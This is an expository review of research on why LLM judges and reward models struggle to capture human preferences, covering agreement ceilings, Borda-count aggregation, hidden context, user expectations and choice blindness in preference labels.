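A judge that always picked the more popular response would agree with people 76% of the time, 6.6 points more often than people agree with each other. It would need no information about who dissents. Suppose the same ten people out of 100 are in the minority on all 60 lopsided pairs, but vote like everyone else on the rest. The judge would then agree with the other ninety people 82% of the time and with these ten only 22% of the time.

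Knowing the split on every pair wouldn't reveal this problem, because the splits would be the same if a different ten people dissented each time. In that case, the judge would serve everyone about equally well. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues similarly argue that learning a separate range of values for each outcome doesn't show whether a sequence of outcomes favours one group throughout or treats both groups fairly.

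The two formulas also show how far a judge can beat human-human agreement. If the larger share is m, the gap between the ceiling and human-human agreement is (1 − m)(2m − 1), which peaks at 12.5 percentage points for a 75–25 split. A judge that beats human-human agreement by more than that is either lucky or predicting something other than a random person's vote.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, while the judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. This gap is possible because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. If people had split in the same proportion on every pair of arguments, 56% agreement would mean a split of about 67 to 33. A judge that picked the majority's choice on 72% of such pairs would agree with a random person about 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 56%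 for another person.

An evaluator who knows only the average human-human agreement, h, can still estimate the ceiling. For choices between two options, it must lie between:

h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, people agreed with each other 81% of the time once ties were left out. This puts the ceiling on how often a judge that sees only the text could agree with people between 81% and 89%. The ceiling is 81% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. If these figures are comparable, at least 11 of its 15 percentage points of disagreement were unavoidable for any judge that saw only the text. This is a rough estimate, because leaving out ties removed different comparisons for GPT-4 than for people.

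The ceiling also implies that judges should do worse where people are more divided. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. The judge's binary verdicts matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but 75.5% when the winning label had two of the five votes. No judge could have avoided all of this drop, since another five people might have chosen a different winner. But divided cases may also be harder to judge, so hidden reasons may not explain the whole drop.

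### How a reward model combines hidden preferences

A reward model gives each response one score, even if people value that response very differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training with the Bradley-Terry loss combines people's preferences according to a well-known voting rule, the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that someone prefers it to another response from the set:

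Borda count of A = average over all responses B of P(A preferred to B)

According to the theorem, the reward model scores A above B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. This assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest loss. At that point, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate (ignoring any penalty on large scores). Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the response that wins most often on average must get the highest score.

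This can produce a surprising order. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose values differ between three groups of people:

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to B. But the reward model ranks B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C while only 60% prefer A to C. (The Borda counts here give each response a 50% win rate against itself.) The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to these win rates, predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

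Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who love A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

The ranking can even depend on which responses the developer samples. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe two equally common types of people who disagree about two responses. Even with unlimited data, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

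This matters for leaderboards as well as reward models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that Chatbot Arena ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula and sampled new and highly ranked models more often. In theory, some sampling patterns could put a model first even though another was many times more useful on average, but they did not find that this worst case had happened. Using an LLM judge doesn't avoid the problem if the evaluator applies the same formula to its verdicts.

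### Many small gains against a few large ones

A vote records which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

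To put numbers on this, suppose 80% of users each gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot leaves the information out, and 20% each gain 10 if it includes it. The average benefit is:

- 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from leaving it out;
- 0.2 × 10 = 2 from including it.

Including the information does more good on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of the votes, so the reward model scores that option higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

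No way of counting the votes can solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two cases in which response A is always worth 0. In the first, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. People split 50–50 between A and B in both cases, so no one can tell from the votes which response is better on average.

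Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss could be, assuming that people choose more reliably when they care more. Suppose someone picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, the best response can be at least about 2.5 times as valuable, on average, as the one picked, whatever voting method is used. For the Borda count, they prove the ratio never exceeds about 6.4 if the developer samples the two responses in each pair independently. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

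The Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0, and another third reverse the values for long and short. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have an average value of 1.33, but the medium summary, with an average of 1, has the highest Borda count. The researchers found a similar discrepancy in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle, but they chose the question to show this and had to use a model to infer how strong people's preferences were.

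One remedy is to ask people how strongly they feel. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five people say how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for each of more than 25,000 pairs. The value for a question about data structures was 6.34, because one response was a full answer and the other was just the error message "#NAME?". The value for two adequate explanations of the nuclear family was only 0.13. Raters reported that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing a response.

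A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. Much of that advantage could come from the first model being trained and tested on the same kind of answer, but the result suggests that the amounts aren't just noise.

Willingness to pay would be an awkward measure for the Pell Grant, though, because the students who need the grant most have the least money to offer. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing the amounts each person offers by how much those amounts usually vary. This would reduce the effect of wealth, but it would also hide that some people care more about everything.

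Maximizing average benefit isn't always the right goal either. It requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

These limits apply to systems that learn only from votes. Even with the context hidden, a prompted judge may know what a Pell Grant is and infer from the text that leaving it out would hurt poorer students far more than including it would bother richer ones. The evaluator still has to decide whether the judge should follow the majority or give more weight to those with more at stake.

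### When hidden reasons cancel out

The objection that hidden reasons make preferences impossible to capture is strongest for individual votes. If a person's choice depends on something the judge can neither see nor infer, the judge can only guess what most people would choose.

Hidden reasons limit a judge much less when it predicts the preferences of a whole population rather than one person's choice, because the share of people who prefer A depends only on the two responses and the mix of people. In principle, a judge could learn that share from past votes without knowing each voter's hidden reasons, such as being in a hurry.

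As with a judge's own errors, the effect of hidden reasons on a ranking of models depends on whether they favour one model. Suppose models X and Y both answer 100 prompts, and one person votes on each pair of answers. Based on the text alone, most people would prefer X's answer on 60 prompts and Y's on 40, and the judge correctly identifies the majority's preference on all 100.

Suppose first that hidden reasons, such as a bad mood or a misread sentence, reverse a fifth of the votes, whichever model wrote the more popular answer. X loses 12 of its 60 wins and gains 8 of Y's 40, so it beats Y by 56 votes to 44. The judge has X ahead by 60 to 40. It gets 20 votes wrong but still picks the right winner, because the same people voted on both models and the hidden reasons reversed the same share of each model's wins.

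Suppose instead that Y writes shorter answers, and a quarter of voters are in a hurry and always choose Y. X loses 15 of its 60 wins and gains none, so Y wins by 55 votes to 45. The judge still has X ahead by 60 to 40, so it picks the wrong winner even though it gets only 15 votes wrong this time.

The evaluator could use these votes to correct the judge by moving 15 points from X to Y. This correction works as long as a quarter of users are in a hurry. If the company later launches the chatbot in a market where only 10% are, X loses 6 wins and beats Y by 54 to 46, but the corrected judge still puts Y ahead by 55 to 45. In this example, the winner changes when the share of hurried users passes one in six, and the judge can't detect a change in that share from the responses.

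Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about when hidden context does no harm. If it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, independently for each, then a reward model ranks responses in order of their average value. (This also requires some mild conditions on the variation.)

That is plausible for lapses of attention but less so for taste. Some readers may love a joke that others hate, while a plain answer gets a mild reaction from everyone. In the three-response example, A's value ranges from 0 to 10 while C's is always 2, so the theorem doesn't apply and the reward model puts the wrong response first.

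### How often preferences diverge, and why

How much this matters depends on how often people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They disagreed strongly on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, with some raters clearly preferring one response and others clearly preferring the other.

Besides verbosity and errors, the researchers identified the following causes in the divided pairs they sampled, and a single pair could have several:

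| What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the response should be | 10% | 10% |
| Whether a response was safe | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot should claim it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

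Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

The raters may not have had the private reasons a real user would have. Most of the prompts came from other people's conversations with chatbots, so the raters often had to guess what the user wanted. One prompt was only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described what such a server does, while the other started to act like one. The user presumably knew which they wanted, but the raters didn't, so some of their disagreement may reflect different guesses about the user's private reasons.

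A well-informed judge would at least recognise which pairs divide people, but the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, it did so for 57.3% of the divided pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when people are divided. A tie would be fairer than picking a winner, but it would still lose information, because it could also mean that nobody cares which response they get.

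Standard reward models did no better. If the gap between a model's scores for two responses reflected how far people agreed, it would usually be smaller for a pair that divided people than for one they agreed on. On MultiPref, the probability that it was smaller was only 0.458 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for one trained on every vote, where guessing would give 0.5. Keeping every vote lets a reward model learn the split in principle, but it wasn't enough in practice. Reward models that predict a range of values did somewhat better.

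A judge's uncertainty is also a poor guide to disagreement among human raters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of judges' possible verdicts with the spread of human ratings. The correlation was weak in most settings on MT-Bench. On HelpSteer2, it was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. This absence matters because people disagree most often about the amount of detail.

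Some of these disagreements are also tied to particular models, so they are likely to bias a ranking. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. A model trained to ask first would therefore lose points across many prompts, even if plenty of users would rather be asked.

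Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' prompts. They read the 50 prompts that one of their reward models identified as most divisive. In 21 cases, the disagreement was over whether to answer or refuse, and the judge preferred the answer every time. In six others, one model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. These are small numbers from prompts chosen for being divisive, so they don't show how much the overall ranking would change.

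The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the judge from penalising a model for a reasonable policy on refusals or clarifying questions. But people would mostly agree on the remaining prompts, so a good score would be little evidence of how well a judge handles differences in taste.

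## Which reasons for a preference never reach the judge?

The shopper in a hurry could have told the judge the reason for their choice by typing "I have two minutes." Other private reasons are harder to convey. A person may like a response because they expected worse, because of a feeling they would struggle to describe, or because it suits a job they never mentioned. Only some of these reasons leave traces in the text. It is also debatable whether a judge should know all of them.

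### What people were told about the model

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's description affects what people think of the model after using it. Each of 162 participants in the US used one of six models, three GPT and three Claude. The GPT models ranged from GPT-3.5, the weakest, to GPT-5, the strongest.

Each participant first read a page introducing a model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, a third about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest about a weaker one.

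Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks, for at least five minutes each. They tried to recreate a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model before and after the session. The ratings before it already differed:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
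| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the session, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but the oversold group's ratings were still higher. That group had even used weaker models on average, because nobody could be oversold on the strongest model or undersold on the weakest. The evidence for this remaining difference is less solid than the evidence for the initial one, because the researchers' main tests covered the ratings before use and the changes during it.

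Each one-tier improvement in the real model, from weakest to middle or from middle to strongest, raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. The description's estimated effect was about a third as large and could easily be due to chance.

Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the work, so this result depends on an LLM judge. Its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of individual human raters, about the same as the correlation between two raters. Such a noisy measure could detect the large differences between models but might miss a small effect of the description.

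The researchers then looked at which factors were associated with a change in someone's impression. Each figure below is the average change in impression, in standard deviations, for a difference of one standard deviation in the factor on the left.

| Factor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
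| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically significant, but noise in GPT-5's scores would hide part of any real link between quality and impressions. The other two factors were strongly related to impressions, but the researchers did not assign them at random. People who liked a model for some other reason may also have said that it met their expectations.

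A judge that reads only the finished work sees neither the description nor the user's confidence. A judge that reads the whole conversation might see a little more. On the task with initials, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages than undersold participants, who worked with the model more collaboratively. These differences were weaker on the other two tasks. The task with initials was the most open-ended and also the last, so it isn't clear whether the effect depends on the kind of task or builds up over a session.

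Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself" goes further than their experiment supports. Their participants were told the name of the model they rated, while voters in Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous models. A voter's general expectations of chatbots apply to both responses, so they should mostly cancel out. Expectations could still matter if voters recognise a model by its style, as the researchers point out. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know which model they are using.

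### What the person felt

A response may amuse, reassure or irritate its reader, and outsiders can only infer this. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well outsiders infer emotions from social media posts. They collected 729 posts from 123 people, who uploaded posts they had written in the past year and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or marked it as neutral.

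Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts. For both people and LLMs, agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The following figures are averages over the emotions.

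| Who labelled the posts | Share of the writers' emotions they found | Share of their labels that matched the writers' |
|---|---|---|
| People from the writer's group | 29% | 38% |
| People from other groups | 24% | 36% |
| LLMs | 50% | 38% |

The LLMs found more of the writers' emotions than the human annotators did, and their labels were right about as often. So this limit applies to any outsider, whether a person or an LLM.

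Outsiders were good at recognizing the writer's emotion when the post put it into words, such as "happy" or "thank you", but bad at it otherwise. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were replies in Reddit discussions that the annotators couldn't see. Some writers marked a post as neutral even though its language seemed emotional.

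The kappas probably exaggerate how badly outsiders misread people. With 27 emotions to choose from, someone who picks "joy" when the writer picked "excitement" gets no credit. Li and colleagues also suspected that some writers had labelled their posts carelessly, but they kept those labels because nobody else can check what a writer felt.

These kappas can't be applied directly to preferences. A post results from what its writer felt, and outsiders have to infer the feeling from the post. With a preference, the two responses cause the reaction, and the judge can read both in full. Many reactions are also widely shared; for example, most people dislike a response that ignores their question. Choosing between two responses is a much coarser judgment than choosing among 27 emotions. A judge can therefore predict many preferences without knowing what anyone felt.

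For preferences as well as emotions, agreement among outsiders is poor evidence that they have understood the person. The LLMs generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, yet they still missed half of the emotions writers reported.

Studies of preference often rely on outsiders in the same way. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and said which system the user would find more satisfying. Two annotators agreed 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189), while annotators and LLM judges agreed 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.337). The judges did well by the usual standard of human-human agreement, but both the annotators and the judges were predicting someone else's preference.

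Judges have looked much worse when researchers asked the users themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a research tool that writes personalised reports from scientific papers. The researchers matched each output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, one of them as similar in style to the disliked output as possible. Four LLM judges then predicted whether the user had liked each output. They did no better than always guessing "liked", which would be right about two-thirds of the time given that ratio.

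This test was hard because a judge could not succeed by recognising a generally bad style. But the judges had the same papers and other context as the users, plus six worked examples. That material either lacked whatever separated the liked outputs from the disliked ones or contained it in a form the judges couldn't use.

### What the user needed the response for

A user's purpose is easier to put into words than a feeling, but most prompts leave it out. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test chatbots, including Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. GPT-4o could give a prompt more than one label, and it labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information.

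One of their examples is the question "Is coffee good for you?" A response about antioxidants and alertness may suit most readers, but not someone with high blood pressure.

The researchers added the missing context as questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Language models wrote these for 1,881 prompts, with about nine questions for each. When human annotators checked them, a majority considered roughly 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

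The most useful comparison for understanding hidden context is between the verdicts evaluators reach with the context and without it. The chatbots answer the bare prompt in both conditions, so any consistent change in the verdicts should come from what the evaluators know. The table shows the percentage of wins for each model in a pair, and the rest are ties.

| Models compared | Judges without context | Judges with context | People without context | People with context |
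|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Context changed the judges' favourite in the first and third pairs and turned a near-tie into a clear lead in the second. It didn't change people's favourite in any pair. With context, the judges came to agree with people on Gemma and Jamba, but judges and people preferred different models in the other two pairs. The human results come from at most 100 prompts per pair, so some of the smaller leads may be due to chance. Still, these results give little evidence that more context will reliably move a judge towards human verdicts.

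The LLM judges and the people seem to have used the context differently. With context, the judges' ties fell from 6–8% of prompts to less than 1%, but people called more ties in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judges check each response against each stated requirement, so small differences decide the winner, while people are willing to call a tie when both responses are good enough.

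Context also made judges agree with one another more. The share of judges who gave the most common verdict rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for people. Both judges and people relied less on surface features such as style and length when they explained their choices. Some apparent disagreements about taste may come from different guesses about who is asking, as with the PostgreSQL prompt.

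However, the contexts were invented. The person who originally asked about coffee may have had normal blood pressure. The study can show that verdicts depend on missing information, but not that a judge given the added context predicts what the original user would have chosen.

### What users leave out even when it matters

Users can describe their circumstances in the prompt but are unlikely to include all of them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects advice on health and money. They asked people with professional experience in these fields to write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each with 14 details such as income and debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered questions that contained none of these details. A judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with a profile and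 once without.

Without a profile, the judge typically scored answers at 5, meaning "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable person, it scored the same answers at about 3, meaning "somewhat unsafe". With low-vulnerability profiles, the scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

The researchers then added one, three or five details to the prompt so that the chatbot could adapt its answer. One set of prompts used the details that LLM users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used those that professionals considered most relevant. With added details, the score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

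The choice of details made no significant difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five details appeared on both. So users seem to know which details matter, at least when asked to rank them. But five details leave out most of the person's situation.

These results have two limits. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against experts' scores, and a judge that reads about someone's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any advice. The judge also rated safety, which can differ from preference, since a person in debt may be delighted with advice that makes their situation worse. The study does show that a score that looks reasonable for an unspecified user can be badly wrong for a particular one.

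### How people test models on their own work

Many users decide which model they prefer by trying models on tasks they need to do. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call this "vibe-testing" in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users, and 82% said they had done it. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing responses side by side. When they judged a response, 92% looked at whether it was correct, 59% at whether it was clear and 41% at whether it fitted the way they worked. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

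In vibe-testing, users choose a task for their own purposes and judge the result by their own criteria, so their private reasons affect both steps. An ordinary benchmark fixes the task and the criteria in advance.

The researchers tried to automate the process for programming tasks. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a model rewrite the benchmark problems as each user might have asked them. LLM judges then compared two chatbots' responses from that user's point of view. As a control, they also used rewordings that added nothing about the user.

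The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on one set of problems.

| Imaginary user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The judge was told who the imaginary user was in every column, so the large changes come from telling the chatbots as well. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, which suited a beginner. Once the prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 could provide one too. A benchmark that leaves out the user's purpose may therefore compare the models' default styles more than their ability to help.

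Adding just one to three words to the prompt, such as asking for a "simple" function instead of a function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3% to 16%. The full rewrites changed the length, constraints and requested style all at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

To check the judges, six graduate students compared some of the same responses from the imaginary user's point of view. The results depended heavily on the type of prompt:

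| Agreement on the overall winner | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| A person and a judge | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Two judges | 90.9% | 100.0% |

On personalised prompts, kappa was slightly below zero both between two people and between a person and a judge. The judges agreed with one another perfectly, partly because the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two of the three judges agreed.

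The 50% figure is weak evidence because the sample had only eight comparisons with personalised prompts. The annotators found these comparisons exhausting, and some admitted skimming the longer responses. They also had to judge on behalf of someone else, and said it was hard to tell whether a response met technical preferences that they didn't share or fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues call these results inconclusive and note that the judges may also have a systematic bias.

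The 89.5% figure has the same weakness. It shows that people and judges imagine a beginner in much the same way when they read the same description, but there was no actual beginner whose preference could be compared with theirs. A proper test would have users bring their own tasks and choose the response they would rather use, then check whether a judge could predict those choices.

### Is it better for a judge not to know?

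A judge is arguably better off without some of this information. If people rate a model more highly because its maker advertised it well, their ratings are a poor guide to what the model can do, a problem that a judge that never saw the advertisement doesn't have. In the expectation experiment, GPT-5's scores followed the strength of the real model, while people's impressions also depended on the description. A company choosing a model to write its sales messages would probably learn more from GPT-5's scores.

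The argument is right for that purpose, but it supports using the judge to measure quality, which can be very different from preference. *GAUGE* (2026) compared the two for chatbots that carry out tasks for simulated users. A panel of people rated how satisfactory each conversation was, and the researchers checked separately whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated satisfactory and in 57.3% of all conversations, so a satisfactory rating was essentially no evidence of success.

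In one case, the researchers cut a conversation off partway through the task. It scored zero for completion, but people rated it 4.6 out of 7, higher than any other deliberately worsened version. An LLM's estimates of satisfaction were no more reliable as a guide to success. Of the 523 airline conversations it rated satisfactory, 325 had failed.

The panel was reading about somebody else's task, so real customers would probably be less satisfied once they found out that nothing had been done. Even so, an evaluator should check directly whether the task succeeded, and has to ask people whether they were satisfied. A judge that is excellent at assessing task success may be useless for assessing satisfaction.

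Most people would agree that a reader's high blood pressure or level of experience should affect a verdict on a response, but an advertisement shouldn't. A judge that sees only the prompt and the responses has none of this information. As a result, marketing doesn't influence its verdicts, but it also rates advice as safe for people who could be harmed by following it.

Reputation can also influence a judge if the evaluator reveals it. Marioriyad and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini changed their verdicts when a label attributed a response to a different source. Hiding the name protects against this, and evaluators can hide it from people too. But human raters who don't know which model they are using can still choose the response that suits their own purpose.

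## Do people know why they prefer one response?

Evaluators can ask people for their private reasons for preferring a response, but people may not know them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people know why they choose what they do. People may also choose differently on another day, in which case they may have no settled preference to explain.

### Causes that people don't mention

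*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

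In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising a related pair raised the frequency of expected answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what would plausibly cause such choices, not by observing their own thinking. If so, people's reasons will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A shopper who mentions being in a hurry is probably right, but a rater who was swayed by which response came first would probably give some other reason.

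The researchers admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants'. Their studies show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens in ordinary choices.

An observer can notice a cause that the chooser doesn't know about. After watching a few dozen customers, someone could have predicted choices better than chance by guessing the stockings at the far right. Similarly, a reward model can learn from votes that raters favour longer responses, even if no rater ever mentions length. A judge may therefore still be able to predict choices that people can't explain, as long as the cause is present in its input.

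### When people describe their choices accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people often know a great deal about how they make choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, much as Cao and colleagues did for LLM judges.

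The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of only 0.44.

People might have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an observer could. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that even correct reasons come from general theories, because the observers had the same theories and had seen the same choices.

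The task made accurate reports easier than they would be for chatbot responses. It listed every attribute, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Readers comparing two chatbot responses have no list of attributes. They can probably report that they wanted more detail, but may not notice that a warmer opening sentence swayed their choice.

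Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the abilities or personality traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted who would be accurate. An evaluator who collects people's reasons would therefore struggle to know whose to trust.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. In most of the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness.

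Later experiments found that how often people notice a swap depends on what they are choosing between and on what counts as noticing. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces but 17.8% of swaps between sad ones. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9% of swaps at the time. Twelve of them reported at least one swap immediately, and another twelve mentioned swaps when asked afterwards about problems with the task, so three-quarters of the participants had noticed something.

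*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people notice swaps without reporting them. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When they later learned about the swaps and tried to identify them, they picked out more than four-fifths of those they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened in response to unreported swaps, as pupils tend to do when someone is surprised.

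Ten participants had said nothing during the experiment, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces. Participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, so they had probably missed or forgotten many of the others. Choice blindness seems to involve both failure to notice swaps and reluctance to mention them, in proportions that depend on the material.

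### Swapping people's choices between AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference labels. Fifty paid online participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, a new page then showed a single response under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

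Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Several LLM raters then compared each justification with the two responses, and a manual check followed:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the response shown was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the response shown | 42 | 21% |
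| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case from the third row, a participant praised "a clear list of steps", but only the response they had rejected contained a list, so this can't have been why they chose the other one. This is the study's best evidence that some people write reasons to fit the response in front of them. An ordinary annotator might do the same without anyone noticing, because a reason written to fit the response they had actually chosen would look sensible.

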